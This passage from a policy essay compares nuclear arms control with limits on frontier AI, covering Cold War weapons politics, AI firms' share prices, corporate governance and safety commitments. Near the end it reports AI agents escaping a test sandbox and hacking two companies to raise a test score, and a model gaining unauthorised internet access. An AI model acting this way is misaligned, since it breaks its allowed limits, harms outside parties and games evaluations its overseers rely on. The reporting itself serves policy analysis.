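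In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the contractor that built the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviet Union had carried out far more missile tests than the CIA admitted. The CIA checked and counted six. Lanphier replied that Convair needed at least twenty tests to make a missile reliable, so either the test count or the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles must be wrong. The two figures did conflict, but the CIA slowly realised that the error was in the forecast. Symington and John F. Kennedy, both presidential candidates in 1960, attacked the government over the supposed missile gap. President Eisenhower had better information from secret spy flights but would not reveal them.

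Self-interest was only one cause of the missile gap crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. A CIA talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), concluded that the intelligence estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it. It attributed the crisis to the surge in Soviet tests and to public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The CIA had a reason to play down its own part, but the Soviet tests had also frightened people with no budget at stake.

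The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the alarm was false and the United States was ahead, yet it went on to approve 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of the programme, explains this number largely as a bargain among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. The false alarm had helped to prompt the Soviet Union to expand its own force, which had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970.

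### Multiple warheads and rival designers

In 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. American officials justified the multiple warheads mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. When a treaty restricted those defences in 1972, the United States kept the warheads and added more.

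In *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood found that MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets, advanced easily because they suited almost everyone involved. Weapons designers found the technology interesting, the Air Force could aim at more targets, and the Navy gained a larger role. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could refuse to buy more missiles because each one would carry more warheads. The military reasons were also genuine, since the Soviet Union might have broken the treaty or improved its defences.

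Putting multiple warheads on each missile made the rivalry more dangerous. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its underground silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100. If each carries three, it needs only 67 and has 33 left. Each side then has more reason to fear a first strike, which worsens the security dilemma. Submarines reduced this danger because an attacker could not find them all.

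The Soviet Union had no private contractors, but its design bureaus competed for state orders. According to Weapons and Warfare, Sergei Korolev, who had built the first Soviet ICBM, designed the R-9 as its successor, and his rival Mikhail Yangel designed the R-16, which became the standard missile for much of the 1960s. At the end of that decade, Yangel and another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, proposed competing missiles for the next generation. Each had powerful supporters in Moscow, and the leadership settled the dispute by building both.

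After the Cold War, an American team led by John Hines interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and designers, who described a defence industry powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed forces had requested. The interviewees had their own reputations to protect, but the industry they described resembles Soviet whaling, where a ministry pursued output without needing a profit.

### Contractors and votes in Congress

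American contractors spread their work across the country, partly to win support in Congress. Rockwell used suppliers in 48 states for the B-1 bomber. The contractors could not stop President Carter from cancelling the aircraft in 1977, but they kept the project going until President Reagan reinstated the bomber in 1981.

Statistical studies have found that senators' ideology predicted their votes on nuclear weapons better than the money their states stood to gain. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found this for votes on missile defence between 1968 and 1970, and Richard Fleisher found it for votes on the B-1. James Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in 1990 about congressional votes on strategic weapons more generally.

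These results do not rule out local influence. Voters in a town that depends on a missile base may elect a politician who sincerely favours missiles, and in a statistical model that politician's votes would appear to result from ideology. Legislators can also protect a local project in committee without a recorded vote. In *The American Warfare State* (2014), Rebecca Thorpe found more support for defence spending among legislators from rural areas that depended heavily on it. Local interests may therefore matter most where there are few economic alternatives to a base or factory.

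The United States bases its ICBMs in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. When it planned how to meet the limits of the New START treaty with Russia, senators from these and other missile states opposed closing silos. Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money on the environmental study it needed before it could remove silos. In 2014 the Pentagon decided to take 50 missiles out of their silos but keep all 450 silos in working order. The treaty permitted this, and the United States could still put the missiles back.

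### The Sentinel missile

The United States plans to replace its Minuteman III missiles, which date from the 1970s, with a new ICBM called Sentinel. Northrop Grumman, the only bidder, won the development contract in 2020. The work includes replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*, 2026).

In early 2024, rising costs triggered a review of the Sentinel programme under the Nunn-McCurdy Act. This law ends a weapons programme after a severe overrun unless the Pentagon certifies that it is essential to national security. The Pentagon certified Sentinel that July at an estimated cost of $140.9 billion, 81% more than its 2020 estimate. It also revoked the programme's approval for full development.

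The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos but decided in 2025 that new ones would be cheaper than repairs. It plans to build 450, one for each existing silo, and may buy land for up to 120 of them, as Hadley reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026). Officials blame the overrun on this construction, not the missile.

A new total cost for the Sentinel missile was not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. On 5 December, an official expected the Pentagon to reapprove full development soon (Wolfe, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, 2026). The Air Force plans the first test flight for 2027 (Stassis, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, 2026) and expects to field it in the early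 2030s (Losey, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026).

The security case for Sentinel is that the old missiles are wearing out, Russia has modernised its own, and China has built hundreds of silos. An attacker would also have to use many warheads to destroy 450 separate targets. But these arguments don't explain why the right number of silos is exactly the number that the three bases already have.

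### What the treaties limited

Despite all these pressures, the nuclear powers agreed to limits and kept many of them for decades. Most agreements left something important unrestricted.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to new countries | The size of the five existing arsenals |
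| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | The number of warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 each | Stored warheads and short-range weapons |

The treaties restrained the arms competition but also redirected it, because the services and laboratories used these openings. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, because Kennedy had promised the military a vigorous underground programme in return for its support. After SALT I froze the number of launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile.

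In 1996 governments agreed to ban all nuclear tests, but the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since the agreement.

Some limits led to large reductions. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, and each country's inspectors monitored the other's compliance. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, with most of the decline in the 1990s. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

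### What made restraint possible

Each side needed to be able to check whether the other was complying. In the test-ban talks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned those that each could detect from outside the other's territory. SALT I became possible once satellites, which had earlier disproved the missile gap, could count missile silos.

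Large arsenals also made exact equality less important. By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack, so a few hundred extra missiles on one side would not decide a war. A government could therefore tolerate some uncertainty, and even some cheating, without risking its survival. It would not have this safety if a rival could gain a permanent lead in AI.

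Better relations between the United States and the Soviet Union mattered more for the deep cuts of the late 1980s than for the early treaties. *Models of Nuclear Disarmament* (Sauer 2024) sets out two explanations for disarmament. The first is that countries disarm when tensions are low, and the second adds domestic forces such as the defence bureaucracy, the peace movement and political leaders. The early treaties fit the first explanation poorly, since the test ban came only months after the Cuban missile crisis and SALT I came during the Vietnam War. The cuts of the late 1980s fit both. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and he gave up far more missiles than the United States did, including a type that his generals wanted to keep.

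Governments often had to persuade their own institutions, as well as their rivals, to accept arms limits. The United States promised its laboratories underground tests in 1963, and provided them with a large programme of computer simulation and experiments when it gave up explosive testing in the 1990s. President Obama promised to modernise the nuclear arsenal while he sought the Senate's approval of New START. These deals helped secure domestic support for the treaties, but they also preserved organisations with an interest in new weapons.

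For smaller countries, outside pressure and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could determine whether they kept nuclear weapons. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons in 1991, although Moscow kept control of their launch codes. Support for keeping them rose from 18% of Ukrainians in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993. Ukraine gave them up by 1996, after the United States and its allies offered money and threatened economic isolation. Sagan argues that the treaty made this easier, because keeping the weapons would have grouped Ukraine with North Korea and Iraq. Russia's later invasions have made the same bargain much less attractive to other countries.

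### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same.

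New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Trump called for a new and better agreement instead of an extension. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. No inspectors verify compliance, and either country can abandon the limits without notice. Both can also add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles.

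China was never part of New START, and its growing arsenal is one reason American officials wanted different terms. If the United States needs enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, Russia may not accept the resulting American total. An AI agreement between the two leading countries would face a similar problem if a third approached their level.

### Whether rivalry or domestic interests decide

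Realists accept that generals and contractors have selfish interests. In Sagan's summary of their view, bureaucratic battles may decide whether a state builds 500 or 1,000 ICBMs, but nearly everyone will agree to respond once an enemy has nuclear weapons. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and goes further, concluding that security concerns underlie both the domestic politics and the norms that Sagan describes.

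The end of the Cold War is some of the best evidence for this reply. Rivalry between the superpowers fell sharply, while the weapons laboratories, contractors and senators from states with missile bases still wanted the work to continue. The arsenals shrank by tens of thousands of warheads, when they should have stayed large if domestic interests had been driving the race. The domestic coalition did manage to keep much smaller things, such as 50 empty missile silos.

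Domestic groups can help to create the perception of a threat, as the Air Force, a contractor and ambitious politicians did in the missile gap. The realist reply assumes instead that a government perceives a threat first and that domestic groups then argue over the response. The weapons that followed the missile gap gave the Soviet Union more to fear, and the choice of weapons can also change the rivalry itself, as multiple warheads did. A treaty consists largely of numbers and types of weapons, the details that realists leave to domestic politics. The services wanted multiple warheads, which helps to explain why SALT I did not limit them, though rivalry may explain why the treaty was necessary.

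The nuclear record suggests that fear between states is a stronger force than domestic interests, though those interests can inflate the fear and weaken the limits. The record may understate what private companies could do under an AI agreement. Convair could sell the Atlas missile only to governments, so the business would have ended if Washington had stopped buying. An AI company can earn money from millions of private customers, and would still want to build a forbidden model after its government had lost interest.

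## Share prices, investors and the cost of slowing down

Investors in an AI company with millions of customers expect its sales to grow. Their trades show how they think a slowdown would affect different companies. Managers have reason to watch the share price, since much of their pay often comes in shares and a high price makes it cheaper to raise money.

### Measuring a reaction to news

Economists use an event study to estimate how a piece of news changed a company's value. They subtract the return they would have expected without the news from the actual return on the company's shares, and call the difference the abnormal return. To estimate the expected return, they often assume that a share usually moves by a fixed multiple, called beta, of the whole market's movement.

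On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called for slower development of the most capable AI. Within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed. Markets first reacted on Monday 14 September, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, closed down 3.4%, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026).

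If Nvidia's beta is 1.5, its expected return was 1.5 × −0.48%, or −0.72%, and its abnormal return was about −2.7%. The table gives the same calculation for AMD, another chip designer, and for the communication services sector of the S&P 500. All the betas are illustrative.

| | Assumed beta | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.5 | −3.4% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
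| AMD | 1.5 | −4.0% | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Communication services | 1.0 | +2.8% | −0.5% | +3.3% |

An abnormal return can also occur by chance. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a gap of 2.7 points or more in either direction would occur on nearly one trading day in five. The falls in other chip companies' shares add less evidence than they seem to, because chip shares tend to move together.

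### Chipmakers and their customers on 14 September

That morning, shares in companies that sell computing equipment fell, while shares in most of the companies that buy it rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Nvidia was down more than 3%, Intel, AMD and Marvell were down 5% to 6%, and an index of chip companies had lost almost 6%. Among large buyers of chips, Google's parent company Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, but Amazon was down about 1.6%.

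AMD had recovered slightly by the close, to a loss of 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Marvell had fallen further, and it, Arm and Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, closed between 7.1% and 9.7% lower. The communication services sector, whose largest members are Alphabet and Meta, closed up 2.8%, so those two companies' morning gains probably lasted. The technology sector closed down 1.7%, but it includes the chipmakers as well as Microsoft, so it is hard to tell from this figure how Microsoft did.

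Other news that day makes the movements harder to interpret. Brent crude oil was above $108 a barrel in the morning, after attacks in the Middle East, and settled at $105.68, 1% higher than on the previous trading day. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and the thirty-year rate rose to 5.38%. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase that Wednesday at 88%. Higher interest rates might explain part of the split between sellers and buyers, because they make data centres more expensive to finance, which would hurt chipmakers more than a company that could pay for construction from its profits.

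They can't explain why the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained 12% to 14%. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and investors seem to have expected companies to spend more on protection. The weekend's news therefore included both a warning and a call to slow down, and an event study cannot easily separate their effects on share prices.

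Shares also fell abroad. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, lost 6%, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost 13%. Investors had a reason besides a possible slowdown to sell SoftBank, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that weekend that the company would postpone its stock market listing. SoftBank's fall is therefore an unreliable estimate of what a slowdown would cost OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares.

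The size of a price change also depends on how likely investors think a slowdown is. If a real slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 40%, an abnormal fall of 2.7% would mean that investors had raised its probability by only about 7 percentage points. Many doubted that a slowdown would happen. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, called the debate a significant new risk for the chip industry but did not expect a fundamental slowdown, because the leading AI companies had just begun investing heavily in new infrastructure. President Trump called the fear of AI "a hoax" the same day, which made government enforcement less likely. The modest falls are therefore weak evidence that a binding limit would cost investors little.

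### Why buyers of computing might gain

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation for the split. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from the ones they have. Luria compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which left it with much more cash.

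Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from its existing data centres, before investment, and spends $80 billion on new ones, keeping $20 billion. If it reduces construction to $30 billion, it keeps $70 billion, and its suppliers lose $50 billion in sales. This saving depends on competitors also cutting back, because the company would eventually lose customers to them if they kept building. Luria said the choice was all or nothing, and that the AI companies were not really slowing down until they announced a halt to training.

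The technology analyst Dan Ives instead saw a chance for Meta and other developers to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, while Chinese companies were still raising money and had no plans to wait. Meta's shares would rise under either explanation. If Luria is right, its shareholders would benefit from a limit that covered everyone, but if Ives is right, they would benefit from staying outside one while others complied, which is profit-driven defection. Ives's explanation is less convincing for Alphabet, whose AI division was already among the leaders and whose head of AI had supported the slowdown.

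Alphabet also sells computing. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A slowdown could reduce future orders of this kind, even while saving Alphabet money on its own models. Chipmakers have no such savings to offset lost sales, so they have more reason than their customers to oppose a limit that binds everyone.

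### Two companies on their way to the stock market

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In it, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argued that neither would slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin thought that even if their leaders sincerely wanted to slow down, the market's reaction gave them a strong incentive not to.

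The two companies then made different choices about listing. OpenAI moved its listing to 2027, and Altman gave safety concerns as the reason. Until it lists, OpenAI doesn't have to justify a slower release to public shareholders every quarter, though it still has to satisfy its private investors. The delay also postpones the detailed disclosures that a listing requires and avoids a nervous market, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI is willing to give up money for safety.

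Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares, and investors still bought them. The company had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a draft filing (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Constantin (2026) called it the biggest offering ever in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The offer price was $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They finished their first day just above $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

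Newly listed shares often rise on their first day because banks tend to price them low, so the gain is weak evidence of what investors thought of a slowdown. They may have expected one to affect every competitor equally, or not expected one at all. The prospectus gave them some reason not to expect one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not limit the pace of development on its own. He also read it as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if the plan failed.

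Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the cost of a slower release is visible in the share price. At $97 a share the company was worth at least $1.7 trillion, so a 3% fall would cost shareholders about $50 billion. Many of those shareholders are employees. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, so they still have a large stake in the later price.

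### Revenue growth and fixed bills

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion in charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than computing under long contracts.

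Its net loss for the first half of the year was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that most of it came from revaluing notes that investors could convert into shares, as the value of those shares rose. The loss is therefore a misleading sign of financial distress. The business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that period and had $131 billion on hand. A company with such reserves does not need to break a limit to survive the year.

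Anthropic's long-term commitments put more pressure on it. It has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, although the payments are spread over many years. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, and customers can reduce their use quickly. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that a missed payment could also put Anthropic in default on other contracts. Commitments like these give a company a reason to resist any limit that might stop its growth.

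A cap on training might cost less than a general slowdown. The same machines can train new models or run existing ones for customers, and Anthropic was paying extra because it had too few computers. If a cap stopped every company from training larger models, each could use its spare computers to serve customers. Revenue would fall later if customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving or bought better ones from countries outside the agreement.

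### Safety warnings in a sales document

A company that sells shares in the United States must tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing used about 69,800 words for this, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the possibility that capabilities will advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. Anthropic also said that its success depended largely on having the best frontier models, so by its own account it must compete at the frontier even though doing so could outrun its safeguards.

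These warnings help protect a company from shareholders who later complain that it hid a danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers risks to investors at length but risks to everyone else only briefly. The law requires the warnings to investors, so their length does not show how much Anthropic would sacrifice to protect the public.

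But the disclosures may make it easier to slow down, because investors who were told that safety work could reduce growth have less reason to complain when it does. Anthropic gave the example of delaying training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A month is a significant delay in this industry, but a stolen model would help Anthropic's competitors, so the delay served its commercial interests too.

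### What directors owe to shareholders

Directors have a fiduciary duty to act carefully and loyally in the interests of the company and its shareholders. American courts usually accept directors' honest and informed business decisions, including those that lower profits for a time, so the law puts less pressure on companies to maximise profit than people often claim. A board that delayed a risky model to avoid lawsuits or a ruined reputation would have a good defence if shareholders sued.

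The duty is stricter when a company is for sale. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). He argues that Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

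Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to avoid that result. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This allows them to choose restraint but does not require it. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a member of the public who thought the company was moving too fast could not.

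The stated purpose can even justify moving faster. Anthropic's founders believed that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A director who shares that belief can treat a faster release as a service to humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal form. Those investors have less to worry about if the directors think that profit and the mission usually call for the same decisions.

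Ordinary shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic. A special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects three of the seven directors and helps choose a fourth. A committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the choice of the fourth. Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the board. Investors who dislike a slowdown can therefore sell their shares but cannot replace the founders. The trust may also be unable to stop the founders if they decide to race.

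### Short-term targets and long-term hopes

Executives often respond to investors even when the law doesn't require it. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if this sacrificed some value, and more than three-quarters would give up value to report smoother earnings. Economists call this short-termism.

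Short-termism could make an AI company move faster or slower. Managers who needed a better quarter might release a model before testing was complete, since the benefits of safety work are distant and hard to measure. They might also postpone an expensive training run, as research was among the first things the surveyed executives said they would cut. The survey covered American companies two decades ago, and it asked executives what they would do rather than observing what they did.

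Investors in AI do not seem especially impatient. At its first closing price, Anthropic was worth about 25 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect large profits years from now. Patience made restraint easier in the repeated game described earlier, but these investors are waiting for growth that a limit might prevent. Patience would lead them to support a limit only if they thought an unrestrained race would destroy more of those future profits than the limit would.

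### Fines, liability and the company that slows alone

Investors price in anything that affects profits, so a government can change a company's choice with fines or taxes. Suppose an oversized training run would bring in $5 billion and the regulator has an even chance of discovering it. A fine above $10 billion would make the run unprofitable on average. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's value at its first market close, so the company could survive paying it. A tax on computing above the cap would also work, and the government would not have to prove that the company intended to cheat. Neither measure can be used against a great power that fears its rival's army, because no authority can tax or fine it.

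Liability is a less reliable deterrent when the possible harm is enormous. Shareholders lose at most what they invested, so a company worth $1.7 trillion has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $2 trillion one. Insurance may not pay for the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Penalties for breaking a limit would therefore have to apply before anyone was hurt.

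The same sensitivity to money makes it costly for a company to slow down alone. It would give up sales, and its competitors could take its customers and staff. The prices of 14 September do not measure this cost, because the leaders of several companies had called for a slowdown together and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed. Anthropic's shares now allow a better test. If they fell much further after Anthropic chose to delay a model than after a government imposed the same delay on it and all its competitors, the difference would be a rough estimate of the cost of slowing down alone.

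Share prices also put pressure on governments. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurts the AI companies could hurt the whole economy. A government willing to fine one company may be unwilling to enforce a limit that lowers the value of its voters' savings. A large fall in share prices could therefore weaken the limit even if every company was prepared to obey it.

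## Reputation, staff pressure and the record of AI companies' promises

A company may keep to a limit that no law or treaty imposes if it has publicly promised to, because it could lose customers, staff and political goodwill by breaking the promise. In the repeated game described earlier, a company that cheats alone gets 15 instead of 10, so a loss of reputation worth more than 5 would deter even a very impatient company from cheating. But customers and staff can react only to breaches they discover, so if the chance of discovery is one in four, the loss has to be worth more than 20.

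### Scores for the 2023 and 2024 promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting what the models could and could not do, rewarding outsiders who found flaws, and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

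Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
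| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Half scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising.

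The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent but secret protection against theft would get no credit for it. But they are also generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. The researchers also could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the promises or would have done the same anyway.

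The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Well-known developers may have more reputation to lose. They also have more staff to write reports, and the commitments suited them better than they suited companies that mostly do not develop models.

Companies came closer to accepting a limit at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by others, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from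 8% to 35%. Companies generally had not said how much risk they would accept or which capabilities would make them pause development, and a promise to stop at a threshold means little if the threshold is never stated. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its word.

Public criticism had some effect when companies published safety documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one some weeks later, but 60 British legislators still accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August. Embarrassment may be enough to make a company publish a report, which costs much less than delaying a model.

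### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several companies have since made their safety policies conditional on what others do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

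Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the unconditional promise in its September 2023 policy to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to Futurism. There was also no strong law that would hold its competitors to the same rules.

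This is the reasoning of a player in the prisoner's dilemma who expects the others to cheat. It may also be correct, since a careful developer that falls behind has less influence over how others build AI. But every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others. The three policies suggest that concern for reputation did not outweigh the fear of falling behind, even at a company that had built much of its public image on caution.

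### The July letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

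A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among these signatories. The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200 and described the letter as a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

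Nobody who signed the frontier lab employees' open letter promised to slow down, so outsiders had nothing to verify. OpenAI responded with a statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

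OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

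These pauses are better evidence of restraint than a letter, since they interrupted work that OpenAI wanted to do. But the account of what stopped, and for how long, comes from OpenAI itself. The company also had reasons to stop that were unrelated to a shared limit, because another escape could have brought lawsuits and government action. The September pause did not cover its products. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 29 September, with training still paused, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products at its annual developer conference. The same day, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking other companies.

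### Amodei's September plan

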